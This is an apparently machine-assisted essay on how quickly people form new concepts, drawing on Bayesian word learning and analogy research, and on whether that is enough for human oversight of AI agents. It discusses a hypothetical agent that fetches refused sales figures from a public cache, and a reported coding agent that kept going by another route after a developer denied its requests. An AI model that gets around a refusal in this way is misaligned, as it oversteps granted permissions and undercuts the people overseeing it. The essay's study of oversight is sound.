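# How quickly people form concepts for new phenomena, and whether that is enough to oversee AI

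## Why would oversight of AI depend on forming new concepts quickly?

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight of artificial intelligence as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. It divides the work into monitoring the system and intervening when "professional judgment, established criteria, or legal provisions" call for it. Laws, company policies and safety plans rely on this oversight as a safeguard, sometimes as the last one. When a system fails in a familiar way, overseers can mostly rely on established criteria and legal provisions. But if it does something nobody has seen before, they usually have only their judgment, and they have to work out what kind of thing is happening before they can decide whether to stop it. Cognitive scientists know a good deal about how people form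 new categories from very few examples, but whether that ability is good enough for overseeing an AI system is a separate question.

### A refused file and a public cache

In a hypothetical case, an analyst at a retail company asks an AI agent to write a report on regional sales. (An agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps by itself, running commands and opening files.) The agent tries to open a file with last quarter's figures, but the server denies it access. The agent then searches the web, finds the same figures in a public cache (a store of saved copies that anyone can open), and uses them to finish the report. The analyst sees the steps appear in a log.

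The log doesn't settle whether this was resourcefulness or intrusion. It could be like an assistant finding a cabinet locked and looking up the same figures in the public library, for which her employer would thank her. It could also be like a contractor fishing the accounts out of a bin behind the building after the client said to stay out of them. The client would not be grateful, even if the bin stood on a public street. No rule covers the cache, because nobody had thought of it.

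*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a study of how practitioners give agents permission to act, reports a similar case from an interview with a software developer. The developer was debugging with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and refused several of its requests. After a while the agent stopped asking and carried on by another route, and the developer could not tell whether that route respected the limits. Salerno and colleagues point out that carrying on after a refusal is not in itself a breach, since an agent may find a legitimate alternative. But "deny" can mean "do not take this action" or "do not pursue this approach at all". The server's refusal in the sales case is ambiguous in the same way, because it may be meant to protect either the file or the figures.

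### Concepts, analogies and overseers

A concept is the mental representation a person uses to decide what belongs to a category and what to expect of its members. Someone who has the concept of a cache can recognise one and expects some of its contents to be out of date. An evaluative concept both describes and judges. "Deceptive", "reckless" and "harmful" express evaluative concepts, and so do both of the analyst's candidates. Calling the agent's step an intrusion, for example, means that it got past a barrier and that it should not have.

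One-shot learning is learning a new category from a single example, and few-shot learning is learning it from a handful. The analyst has learned in one shot if she treats the cache episode as the first example of a new category and can recognise the next example when it involves a different agent and no cache. An analogy treats a new case like a known one because the parts of each are related in the same way. The library and the bin are both analogies for what the agent did, but they support opposite verdicts.

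An overseer is a person who rates, monitors, approves or stops what an AI system does. The analyst is one, whatever her job title.

### What overseers do and how long they have

Some overseers are raters, who read a finished answer, or compare two, and give a score. Nothing further happens while they think, so only their employer's schedule limits how long they can take. But they see only what the system produced. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who work with coding agents, separates checking the code an agent writes from checking the actions it takes along the way, because the effects of those actions may never show up in the code. A rater who received only the sales report would find correct numbers in it and give it a good mark.

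Watching an agent at work leaves far less time. One of the 18 practitioners interviewed by Salerno and colleagues complained of having to click something "every 10 seconds". In the survey that followed, 107 people answered the questions on permissions: 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% that they skim them and 20.6% that they approve by default. Respondents probably overstate how careful they are. Salerno and colleagues also cite a 93% approval rate for permission prompts in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Most of those requests may be harmless, so the rate alone doesn't show how much thought users give each one.

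People deciding whether to release an AI system have days or weeks. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which someone corrects or halts a single output, from systemic oversight, which often uses aggregate data over a longer period and aims to prevent future harm. A team deciding whether to release the sales agent could collect a thousand logs and argue about every case in which it found another route after a refusal. Shutting down a system that is already running may involve the same people and evidence, but harm can continue while they deliberate. Stopping it may also come too late. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that emergency switches and rollbacks may not work for agents that operate in novel situations or take irreversible actions. For example, stopping the sales agent would not retrieve a report it had already emailed to a supplier.

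### Oversight and control

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes control from oversight, though the word "oversight" is often used for both. Control is operational and acts before or during the event to prevent failure. Oversight either comes after the event or belongs to policy and governance, and it aims to detect failures, repair them or give people reasons to avoid the next one. In the sales case, the server's refusal is control, and so is the analyst pressing the stop key if she does it in time. Reviewing the week's logs on Friday is oversight. Manheim and Homewood accept that the distinction is not sharp. A person who watches in real time and calls a halt is doing what they call active oversight, which works by triggering control. An overseer, as defined above, may do any of these things.

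New concepts matter for oversight because, according to Manheim and Homewood, control requires either limits defined beforehand or immediate human judgment about what to allow. A car's fuel injection runs too fast for anyone to supervise, but it doesn't need supervision because engineers can specify every state that matters. Nobody can do that for an agent with web access and a loosely worded task. Its owners can write rules for the approaches they foresee, but the person at the screen has to judge the rest.

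Asking users to write more rules does not obviously help. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes a comparison of three arrangements: a person approves each action, an automated reviewer does so, or users write policies in advance. Salerno and colleagues summarise an experiment of this design in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. The policies users wrote blocked less overreach than either alternative. Participants set most of their rules to "ask", which returned the decision to them at the moment of action, and people explicitly approved most of the actions that overstepped.

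Judgment at that moment can fail because people lack either time or understanding. Manheim and Homewood describe a mismatch of speed in which harm occurs before a person can understand and react. A further review can catch a mistake that reviewers missed through a simple slip, but it does not help if they lack the understanding needed to find that type of failure. An analyst with no concept for what the agent did at the cache will miss it on the second pass as she did on the first. Manheim and Homewood are pessimistic about autonomous systems that pose "unknown unknown" risks, and warn against treating either oversight or control as sufficient for them.

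### What European law asks of overseers

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, nevertheless gives human overseers a part in dealing with the unexpected. Its Article 14 concerns systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026: providers must design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to

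- understand what the system can and cannot do and monitor it, with a view to "detecting and addressing anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance";
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine puts out;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

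"Unexpected performance" is the hard part to oversee. An overseer can check for known failures against a list, but to recognize that something unexpected is also wrong, she has to place it in a category that isn't on the list.

These duties do not bind anyone yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amends the Act so that they apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives the same dates and cites delays in technical standards as one reason for the postponement.

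The article also covers less than people usually mean by oversight. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a seminar report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg notes that the article covers only oversight during use, by someone who is able to intervene. It doesn't cover decisions made before release, and an agent that writes sales reports may well not count as high-risk.

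### The argument under test

Leaving the unexpected to a person makes sense only if something like this argument holds:

1. People can learn a new category from one or a few examples.
2. They learn evaluative concepts in the same way.
3. They do so before the harm happens.
4. The concepts they form are sound.
5. Therefore people can oversee AI systems in situations without precedent.

The argument is appealing because the analyst does not need a thousand cache incidents to suspect that she is looking at a kind of thing and not a one-off. But any of the premises could be true while the next one fails. A person might learn a new kind of object at a glance and be much worse at learning kinds of wrongdoing, where what matters (an intention, a permission, a consequence) may not be visible. She might form a good evaluative concept a day late, or form one within seconds and get it wrong. The last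 possibility is probably the most troublesome, because a hasty concept can feel as apt as a good one and is likely to become a rule. An analyst who settles on "intrusion" bans every cache, so the agent loses a harmless source, while one who settles on "resourcefulness" allows the next case without scrutiny.

The premises also omit some conditions that oversight depends on. According to Gaube and colleagues, monitoring works only if overseers have the right information, notice the relevant cues in it and interpret them correctly, and intervention also requires the authority and the means to act. Forming a concept helps mainly with interpretation, and somewhat with noticing. It doesn't help an analyst whose log omits the web search. The argument can therefore fail in practice even if all its assumptions about the human mind are true.

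### Four tests of a sound concept

We can check whether a concept is sound by testing whether it stays stable over time, competent judges share it, it predicts consequences, and it holds up when people learn more. Suppose the analyst settles on a candidate definition under which an agent intrudes when it gets by another route what a system has refused it.

We can test whether her judgment is stable by giving her the same log a month later with the names changed. She might call the step an intrusion the week after a colleague's data leak, then call it clever work when a deadline is close. Her verdict would then depend on her circumstances, since only the names in the log changed. Passing this test would show less than failing it, because people can be wrong in the same way for years.

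The analyst needs other people to check whether her concept is shared, so the company's security engineer and an experienced market researcher read the log separately. The engineer holds that the refusal settled the matter, so the route taken afterwards is irrelevant. The researcher holds that opening something anyone may open can't be an intrusion. If they still disagree once they have the same facts, the analyst's concept is still only her own. She has to choose judges for their record and knowledge, not for whether they side with her, and two engineers who trained together may agree because they share a mistake.

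If she calls this "intrusion", she should also expect the agent to get around more important refusals, for instance by using a password someone left in a script. A colleague who calls it resourcefulness should expect the agent to leave the password alone. The company could test this by giving agents tasks with a refused file and a stray password, then comparing how often the password is used by agents that had used the cache and by agents that had given up. If both groups are equally likely to use it, then calling the first step "intrusion" expressed disapproval but didn't help predict what the agent would do next.

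The hardest test of the candidate concept is fuller information. Suppose the analyst asks why the server refused. In one version, another program had the file open and the server locked it for a minute. Nobody meant to withhold anything, so "intrusion" seems a silly word for what happened. In another, the owner had withdrawn the figures because they included customers' names, and the cache still held the old copy. In that case, it is a poor excuse that anyone could open the copy. A good concept should give different verdicts when the facts differ, so the change in verdict doesn't count against the candidate. It fails because it treats every refusal as a sign that somebody wanted the data kept back, which the one-minute lock shows is false. Knowing both versions, the analyst would redefine the concept around what the owner meant to withhold. She needed only one example and a little background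 to reach this better concept, but the background was not in the log.

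## How can people learn a category from a single example?

The cache episode fits many categories. The agent used a public cache, it found another way to get what a server had refused it, and it finished a report without asking for help. Any of these descriptions could be the one to remember when the next agent does something odd, and the log doesn't show which. Children learning to talk face the same difficulty. Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, list some of the things a child could take "dog" to mean on hearing it as a Dalmatian called Max runs past: dogs, Dalmatians, animals, Max himself, spotted things, running things, or the front half of a dog. Yet two- and three-year-olds tend to learn roughly the right meaning from a few examples, often without anyone pointing out things that are not dogs.

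One influential explanation is Bayesian concept learning, in which learners consider many candidate categories and use the rules of probability to update their confidence in each. The theory explains how so little evidence can be enough, and what must be true of the learner and the examples for this to work.

### The number game

Tenenbaum's *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* illustrates the theory with a guessing game. A computer program accepts some of the whole numbers from 1 to 100 and rejects the rest. The player sees one or more numbers that the program accepts, then judges how likely it is to accept other numbers. Eight people played, rating 30 test numbers in each round.

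People who saw only 16 rated most numbers about equally likely to fit the same rule, with a mild preference for those that resembled 16 (8 over 9, or 17 over 87). When they saw 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated powers of two close to certain and everything else close to impossible. When they saw 16, 23, 19 and 20, they expected others of about that size, and their ratings fell below one half for numbers more than two or three outside the range of the examples. So four examples could lead people to an all-or-nothing rule, even though "even numbers" or "numbers under 80" would also have fitted 16, 8, 2 and 64.

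Tenenbaum's model starts with hypotheses, the candidate categories a learner can consider. Here each hypothesis is a set of numbers. Tenenbaum used 5,083 of them, consisting of every run of consecutive numbers plus mathematical sets such as odd numbers, primes, multiples of seven and numbers ending in 3.

Each hypothesis has a prior, the probability the learner gives it before seeing any examples. Tenenbaum divided half the probability equally among the mathematical sets and spread the other half over the runs, giving more to runs of medium length.

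The likelihood is the probability of seeing these particular examples if a given hypothesis is right. Tenenbaum assumed that the examples are random draws from the category. If a category h has |h| members, each member then has a chance of 1/|h| of coming up in any one draw, and a series of n examples has the likelihood

(1/|h|)^n

provided that h contains all of them. If it leaves one out, the likelihood is zero. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood, then rescaling the results so that they add up to one, gives the learner's confidence in each hypothesis after seeing the examples. This is the posterior. To judge a new number, the learner adds up the posteriors of all the hypotheses that contain it.

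The formula favours small categories over large ones, more strongly with each further example. Tenenbaum calls this the size principle. There are 50 even numbers from 1 to 100, but only six powers of two (2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64, leaving out 1). The chance that 16 comes up as the example is 1 in 50 if the program accepts even numbers and 1 in 6 if it accepts powers of two. Seeing 16 favours powers of two by 50/6, or about 8 to 1. Seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64 favours them by (50/6)^4, or about 4,800 to 1. All four numbers are consistent with "even", but four random even numbers would rarely all be powers of two.

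The learner must also multiply these ratios by the priors. Suppose she starts out thinking even numbers are a hundred times more plausible than powers of two. After seeing the number 16, she still prefers even numbers by about 12 to 1, but after all four examples she prefers powers of two by about 48 to 1.

Priors matter even more for categories that would never occur to most people. Two of the candidates in this table fit the four examples better than powers of two do:

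| Candidate category | Members | Likelihood of 16 | Likelihood of 16, 8, 2 and 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even numbers | 50 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 6,250,000 |
| Powers of two | 6 | 1 in 6 | 1 in 1,296 |
| Powers of two except 32 | 5 | 1 in 5 | 1 in 625 |
| Only 2, 8, 16 and 64 | 4 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 256 |

The last candidate has the highest likelihood, but it can't be used to predict any other number. Xu and Tenenbaum point out that a learner who gave every logically possible set the same prior probability would always prefer the set containing just the examples, and so would never generalise. People can generalise because they assign arbitrary sets very low prior probability.

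The same arithmetic shows why a single number leaves people undecided. In Gureckis Lab's *Bayesian Number Game*, an online demonstration of the model, the posterior probability after seeing only 16 is 0.33 for powers of four, 0.16 for powers of two, 0.10 each for squares and numbers ending in 6, and 0.02 for even numbers. No single rule is probable enough to settle whether the program accepts 8.

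The model accounted for 91% of the variation in the players' ratings. A version that considered only what a number had in common with the examples accounted for 74%, and one that always chose the smallest category that fit the examples accounted for 47%. However, the experiment had only eight players. Tenenbaum also drew up the list of hypotheses himself, guided by how people judge the similarity of single digits, so the experiment is better evidence for how people weigh hypotheses than for where the hypotheses come from.

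### Learning words

Fast mapping is psychologists' term for learning a word from one or two uses. Carey and Bartlett ran the first study of it in 1978, as Xu and Tenenbaum recount. An adult pointed children towards two trays, one blue and one olive green, and asked for "the chromium tray, not the blue one". After one or two requests, many children worked out that "chromium" meant the olive colour, and about half still remembered the link some five weeks later. The setting helped them a good deal, because they could see both trays and could infer from the contrast with "blue" that the new word was probably a colour.

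Xu and Tenenbaum tested whether the size principle applies to words. They showed 22 students pictures of animals, vegetables and vehicles with made-up names such as "fep" and asked them to pick out the other feps from 24 pictures. After one example, such as a Dalmatian, the students chose 96% of the closest matches (other Dalmatians), 76% of the looser matches (other dogs) and 9% of the distant ones (other animals). After three examples, such as three Dalmatians, the figures were 95%, 16% and 1%. The two extra Dalmatians are still consistent with "fep" meaning "dog" or "animal", but if it meant "dog", three feps picked at random would probably include another breed.

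When the three examples differed more, people generalised further. After seeing three different kinds of dog, the students chose 91% of the matches at the level of "dog" and 4% of those at the level of "animal". After seeing three different kinds of animal, they chose 87% of the other animals.

Xu and Tenenbaum found a similar but less sharp pattern in three- and four-year-olds. In one experiment, an adult named either the same pepper three times or three similar peppers once each, so all the children heard the word equally often. Across the different kinds of object, children who had seen one example accepted 40% of the looser matches, while those who had seen three accepted 6%. An overseer who reads three reports of agents misbehaving also has to distinguish repetition from new examples, which is harder because the reports may describe one incident in different words.

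### Unfamiliar shapes and unseen species

People in these experiments already knew about dogs and peppers, so they mainly had to work out which of their existing categories a new word referred to. The analyst's task is closer to forming a category for something unfamiliar.

Many researchers think that people who see one new object infer a generative model, an idea of the process that produced it, which they can use to imagine further examples. Lake and colleagues applied this idea to handwritten characters in 2015. Tiedemann and colleagues (2022), in *One-shot generalization in humans revealed through a drawing task*, tested it with eight abstract shapes that did not resemble real objects. For each shape, 17 people each drew 12 new objects that belonged to the same category but were not copies, for a total of 1,632 drawings.

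Most of the drawings were new. When other people compared them with deliberate copies of the shapes, they picked out the copy 95% of the time. Another 15 people sorted a selection of the drawings into the eight categories and got 86% right overall and 79% right for the drawings least like the originals, while guessing would have given 12.5%. The people who made the drawings had tended to keep the features that stood out, such as angles or curves. When Tiedemann and colleagues swapped the distinctive parts of two shapes, people also swapped the categories they put the shapes in.

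In *Can Humans Do Less-Than-One-Shot Learning?* (2022), Malaviya, Sucholutsky and colleagues tested whether people can learn more categories than they have examples. They showed 70 adults stick figures of two dinosaurs, along with the percentage of each dinosaur's ancestry that came from each of three unknown species. For example, one dinosaur might be half Species 2 and half Species 3, and the other half Species 1 and a quarter each of the rest. In 12 of the 14 sets of percentages, neither dinosaur was purely one species, and in the other two, one dinosaur belonged wholly to Species 3. Participants then judged which species each of 20 more figures was closest to. These figures combined the features of the two original dinosaurs in different proportions.

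Each participant did the task twice, with the same percentages but different dinosaurs, and gave matching answers 74% of the time. Participants who had seen the same percentages agreed with each other 68% of the time. Chance agreement would have been 33% in both cases. For two of the 14 sets of percentages, the answers did not vary reliably with the dinosaur that participants were judging. But most people seem to have worked out roughly what the three species would look like, including those they had never seen in pure form, and compared new dinosaurs with those imagined types.

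Both experiments measure agreement. Someone sorted a drawing "correctly" if they matched it to the shape that had inspired it, and no other fact about the shapes could have proved both the sorter and the person who drew it wrong. This is good evidence that people quickly form concepts that others share, which is one test of a sound concept, but not that those concepts predict anything. Two overseers may agree on what counts as an intrusion and both be wrong about what the agent will do next.

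### Priors that fit the problem

Thalmann and Schulz (2025) are more cautious about human generalisation in their review of the research. They think people generalise well immediately when a category depends on a simple rule about one noticeable feature, because a lifetime of experience helps them narrow the possibilities. When a category depends on several features in a complicated way, people may settle on a simple rule that is wrong, or they may need thousands of examples, with feedback on their answers, to learn something close to the right one.

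One study trained people and rats to sort stimuli into two categories, either by a single feature or by a combination of two. With enough training, both species learned both tasks equally well. When given new stimuli, the rats did about as well as before on both tasks, but people did much worse on the task that required combining features. In a similar experiment, about a third of participants relied on a simple rule although it clearly wasn't the best description of the categories. People also learn straight-line relationships faster than curved ones and tend to treat a curve as a line. Once they have learned which features matter, they find it hard to switch when different ones become relevant.

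A preference for simple rules is a kind of prior. With only one example, the prior mostly determines what a person learns, so how well people learn quickly depends on how well their priors fit the domain. People have had years to correct their priors about animals and household objects. A child who calls a cat a dog, for example, is soon corrected. But an analyst who has worked with AI agents for six months has had little chance to learn which of their behaviours go together. She will probably draw her hypotheses from what she knows about employees and burglars, and the right category may not be among them.

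If a learner gives the correct hypothesis a prior of zero, further examples don't help her, because its posterior stays at zero however many of them fit it. They only make her more confident in the best of the wrong hypotheses. Laboratory tasks partly hide this problem because they usually offer only a few features. Thalmann and Schulz contrast them with John Snow's discovery that cholera outbreaks in London were associated with a particular well, which they compare to finding a needle in a haystack. An analyst with a log of several thousand lines faces a similar problem.

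### Incidents that somebody happened to notice

The size principle also assumes that the examples are a random sample of the category. This was roughly true when an adult pointed to a few feps, but overseers learn about the incidents that set off an alarm, that prompted a complaint or that a colleague noticed.

Suppose that agents at the analyst's company have 50 equally common ways of getting around a refusal, and that six of them involve the open web. The monitoring software records only web traffic. Over a year the analyst hears of four incidents, all involving the web. If she treats these as a random sample, she is in the same position as the players who saw 16, 8, 2 and 64. The four incidents are (50/6)^4, or about 4,800, times as probable under the narrow category "getting around a refusal through the web" as under the broad category "getting around a refusal". She therefore writes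 a rule about web access, which doesn't cover an agent that asks a second agent to open the file.

She used the wrong likelihood. The software could only have shown her web incidents, whichever category was right. Once she accounts for this, each incident has a likelihood of 1/6 under both hypotheses. The ratio is 1 to 1, so the four incidents give her no reason to prefer the narrow category.

The same problem arises even if the software does catch the other 44 ways of getting around a refusal, but only a tenth as often. Those 44 then count as 4.4, so the broad category has an effective size of 10.4 instead of 50. Four web incidents would favour the narrow category by (10.4/6)^4, or about 9 to 1, which is far weaker evidence than 4,800 to 1. Each additional incident collected through the same software compounds the exaggeration.

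People can take into account how examples were chosen when they see the choice being made. Xu and Tenenbaum describe a further study in which an adult named one novel object a fep. In one condition, she then pointed out two more feps that looked very similar. In the other, she asked the learner to find two more and promised children a sticker if both were right, so learners cautiously chose objects much like the original. Both conditions therefore produced almost the same three examples. Preschoolers and adults alike applied the word only to the narrow category when the adult had chosen the examples, but to the broader one when they had chosen the examples themselves. That was reasonable, because their own cautious choices gave no evidence of how far the category extended.

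In that study, the learner saw the selection happen, but the analyst may not know what her monitoring software leaves out, and she can't learn this from the incidents themselves. She would have to ask how each incident was found and what kinds of incident could not have been found that way.

Public attention also affects which examples people see. *The 99th percentile illusion in AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that widely shared AI episodes come from the extreme end of what systems produce and differ from what ordinary users see. The post is about striking behaviour in general, but dramatic failures probably also spread more easily than dull ones. Someone who learned from the news what an AI failure looks like might not count a wrong figure in a sales report as one.

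### From one answer to the next

Overseers also generalise about the systems themselves, using what they have seen a system get right or wrong to decide where else to trust it. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how people do this. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 of these judgments, using questions from 79 tasks in subjects such as law, mathematics and logic.

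For most random pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one did not change people's estimates about the other. When answers did matter, wrong ones tended to matter more. Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model to predict the revisions, and its average predicted probability of a revision was 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.32 after a right one. For example, a wrong answer to a basic question about colour was likely to change expectations about a hard chemistry question, while a right answer was not. This would be a sensible way to judge a person, since someone who knows advanced chemistry would normally know about colours.

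A language model's correct answer to one question can mislead people about how it will do on another. Llama-2 (70B), a model from 2023, answered a question about consumer spending correctly but failed a basic arithmetic problem. It also kept track of players swapping positions in a football match, then got a nearly identical question wrong. In both cases, seeing the correct answer made people more confident that the model would get the other question right.

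A more capable model can therefore give worse results in practice. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable calculus. The second model is at least as good on every question. But a user who sees it succeed at multivariable calculus may give it all her mathematics, including the single-variable calculus it gets wrong, while she gives the first model only arithmetic.

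Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight models by scoring how well people's expectations matched the models' answers. When a user needed to be only 50% confident to rely on an answer, GPT-4 had the best score, at 0.569 out of 1. When mistakes were so costly that the user needed to be 99% confident, GPT-4 had the worst, at 0.379, while the much smaller Alpaca scored 0.392. The differences at 99% are small, and the researchers estimated people's expectations with their trained model instead of asking people about each system. The eight models are also long out of date. Later studies have examined the reason for the errors, which matters more than the ranking.

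Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, argue that people assume whatever is hard for humans is hard for AI. ChatGPT 3.5 correctly answered 82% of their 414 school mathematics problems, and people 67%. How hard a problem was for people was unrelated to whether ChatGPT got it right. Participants still expected ChatGPT to do worse on the problems people found hard, but the effect was only about half as strong as when they predicted another person's answers. They lowered their expectations most after ChatGPT failed an easy problem and raised them most after it solved a hard one.

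Experience did not fully correct this. In another experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux had participants choose 60 times whether to give a problem to a human or an AI, and told them after each choice whether it had succeeded. The AI was better at problems that people find hard and worse at easy ones, so the best policy was to give the AI the hard problems and the human the easy ones. When the AI had a name and a humanlike manner, 34% of participants ended up giving it every problem, compared with 15% when it was presented as a "black box". Each group had fewer than 60 people, but the result suggests that a humanlike manner encourages users to apply expectations to AI that suit only humans.

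Dreyfuss and Raux also showed 905 current and expectant parents some useless answers from a parenting chatbot. Asked which car seat to buy, the chatbot might explain where to install one, which is a mistake a person could make, or it might make a stranger mistake and give advice on baby food. Other parents had rated the two kinds of answer as equally useless. But 49% of those who saw the more humanlike mistakes later chose a link to the chatbot over one to parenting articles, compared with 39% of those who saw the stranger ones. Most of the chatbot's answers were very useful, so the strange mistakes were a poor guide to its overall quality. An overseer shouldn't ignore a strange mistake, since it may be the first sign of an unfamiliar fault, but its strangeness doesn't show how often the system fails.

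People also tend to expect an AI's performance on one task to predict its performance on others. Participants in the experiments in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) kept this expectation even after seeing evidence against it. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used one simulated AI to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about images, with a different accuracy for each task. People whose estimate of its accuracy was ten points higher at the end of one task began the next with an estimate three to four points higher. Some carry-over is reasonable when a user knows nothing else about the new task. But within each task, people revised their estimates only about half as much as Bayes' rule requires, so mistaken initial estimates took longer to correct.

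An AI's error can also affect people's view of systems that had no part in it. *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (2026) reports four experiments in which people generalised more broadly from an AI's error than from a comparable human one, apparently because they thought AI was inflexible and unable to learn from its mistakes. Generalising from one system to another is reasonable if they share a fault, as two products built on the same model might, but not if they have little in common apart from the label "AI".

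Similar errors arise when people predict what an AI will choose to do, which is often what an overseer most needs to know. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted an AI system's choices in a series of decision problems. On average, their predictions were much closer to people's choices than to the AI's. The analyst could make the same mistake if she predicted whether the agent would use a stray password by imagining an employee who had looked up the sales figures in a public cache, because the agent might not do what that employee would.

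## How do people extend old ideas to new cases, and when do they choose the wrong one?

If the right category isn't among a learner's hypotheses, more examples won't add it. An analogy sometimes can, because it lets people try the structure of something they know on something new. An analyst who compares the agent at the cache to a burglar has seen only one such episode, but she can immediately apply the many things she knows about burglars. Most of what she then believes about the agent comes from burglary, so the comparison will help her if the two cases work alike but otherwise mislead her.

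### How an analogy works

Psychologists call the familiar case the source and the new one the target. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science divides the use of an analogy into retrieval, mapping and evaluation. In retrieval, the target reminds someone of a source. In mapping, she pairs the parts of the source with those of the target. If something in the source has no known counterpart in the target, she may infer that the target has it too. In evaluation, she checks that the pairing is consistent, that the inferences don't contradict what she knows about the target, and that they are relevant to her goal.

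Structure-mapping theory, which the psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed in the early 1980s, explains the mapping step. *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer* (Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus, 1993) defines an analogy as a one-to-one mapping in which the relations among the parts of the source also hold among the parts of the target, whether or not the parts themselves are alike. The standard example is Ernest Rutherford's comparison of the atom to the solar system, in which the nucleus corresponds to the sun and the electrons to the planets. The sun and a nucleus have little in common as objects, but each attracts smaller things that orbit it.

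The theory has two consistency rules. First, each part of the source can correspond to only one part of the target, so the sun can't correspond to both the nucleus and an electron. Second, if two relations correspond, the things they relate must also correspond, so anyone who matches "the sun attracts the planets" with "the nucleus attracts the electrons" has to pair the sun with the nucleus.

Many mappings satisfy both rules, and people prefer those that preserve a connected system, above all a chain of causes. For example, a story in which A causes B and B causes C is analogous to one in which x causes y and y causes z. It is not analogous to one in which x causes y and z causes x, although that story also has two causal links among three events.

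Forbus, Gentner and Law (1994), in *MAC/FAC*, review some of the evidence that people map in this way. In one experiment, people read analogies and chose which of two shared facts mattered more to the match. They chose the one connected to a matching cause. In another, people explained how the Gulf War compared to the Second World War, with Saddam Hussein as Hitler. Those who paired President Bush with Churchill also paired the United States with wartime Britain, while those who paired him with Roosevelt paired it with the United States of the 1940s. Nearly everyone was consistent, but they disagreed about which pairings to make. So two competent overseers could start from the same comparison, follow the rules and still reach different conclusions.

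### The burglar and the librarian

The cache episode has at least two plausible sources. A burglar finds a front door locked, walks round the house, climbs in through an open window and takes the jewellery. A librarian finds the storeroom locked when a reader asks for a report, so she gets another copy from the open shelves of a branch across town. The parts correspond as follows:

| The agent's log | Burglar | Librarian |
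|---|---|---|
| Agent | Burglar | Librarian |
| Last quarter's figures | Jewellery | Report |
| Server's refusal | Locked door | Locked storeroom |
| Public cache | Open window | Open shelves at another branch |
| Analyst who gave the task | Nobody | Reader who asked |
| Reason for the refusal (missing from the log) | The owner wants to keep strangers out | The storeroom is closed for the day |

Both sources match the main chain of causes, in which an obstacle leads someone to look for another route and that route leads to success. The librarian matches slightly better, because somebody asked her for the report and nobody asked the burglar for the jewellery. But an analyst who favours the burglar can fix this by adding a dealer who ordered the theft. To stay consistent, she must then cast herself as the dealer, which she may not have intended.

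The last row matters most because the analyst's verdict in section 1 depended on why the server had refused, which the log didn't show. Each source includes a reason, so she fills the gap with the one from the source she thinks of. If she thinks of the burglar, she infers that the owner wanted the figures kept back and that the agent went ahead regardless. She then expects it to try other ways in and to hide where it has been. If she thinks of the librarian, she infers that nobody would have minded. She then expects the agent to say where it found the copy and to stop if someone tells it that the material is confidential.

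These inferences are guesses, and the analyst can check some of them. Burglars hide how they got in, so comparing the agent to a burglar predicts that it will conceal its route. If the sales report lists the cache as its source, she should drop that prediction. The owner may still have wanted the figures withheld, but she has to ask the owner to find out. She will do so only if she notices that the log contains no reason and that she took hers from the comparison to a house burglary.

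This assumes that she thinks of both sources. If she thinks only of the burglar, she can map it carefully onto the new case and never compare it with a better source.

### The tumour and the fortress

People often fail to think of a useful source. The best-known demonstration of this uses a medical puzzle that the psychologist Karl Duncker published in 1945. A doctor wants to destroy a tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to kill the tumour would also kill the healthy tissue they pass through, and weaker rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that they are strong only where they meet.

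Only about 10% of people find this solution unaided. Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak gave people a story to read beforehand about a general who captures a fortress by dividing his army into small groups and sending them along different roads at the same time. As Gentner and colleagues recount, about 30% then solved the problem. When the experimenters said that the story might help, about 75% did. (Forbus and colleagues put this figure at 80 to 90%.) The hint told people nothing new about the general, so most of those who had failed must have remembered enough of the story but not thought of using it.

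Even the 30% may overstate people's ability to find an analogy for themselves, because they read the story and the problem in one session and may have guessed that the two were connected. Holyoak and Koh (1987), in *Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer*, separated the two by recruiting psychology students whose textbook explained the radiation problem. Three to seven days after their class discussed it, the students came to a laboratory and tried to repair an expensive light bulb with a broken filament. A laser strong enough to fuse the filament would shatter the glass. Of the 21 students who had studied the radiation problem, 81% thought of using several weak lasers from different directions, compared with only one of the ten students with other textbooks.

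That is a much better result than the story about the general produced, and Holyoak and Koh attributed the difference to similarity, since a laser is much more like an X-ray than an army is. In a second experiment, they varied the light bulb story before giving people the radiation problem. Some versions changed the surface by replacing the laser with ultrasound. Others changed the structure, so that the glass was no longer at risk and the scientists used several machines only because no single one was strong enough.

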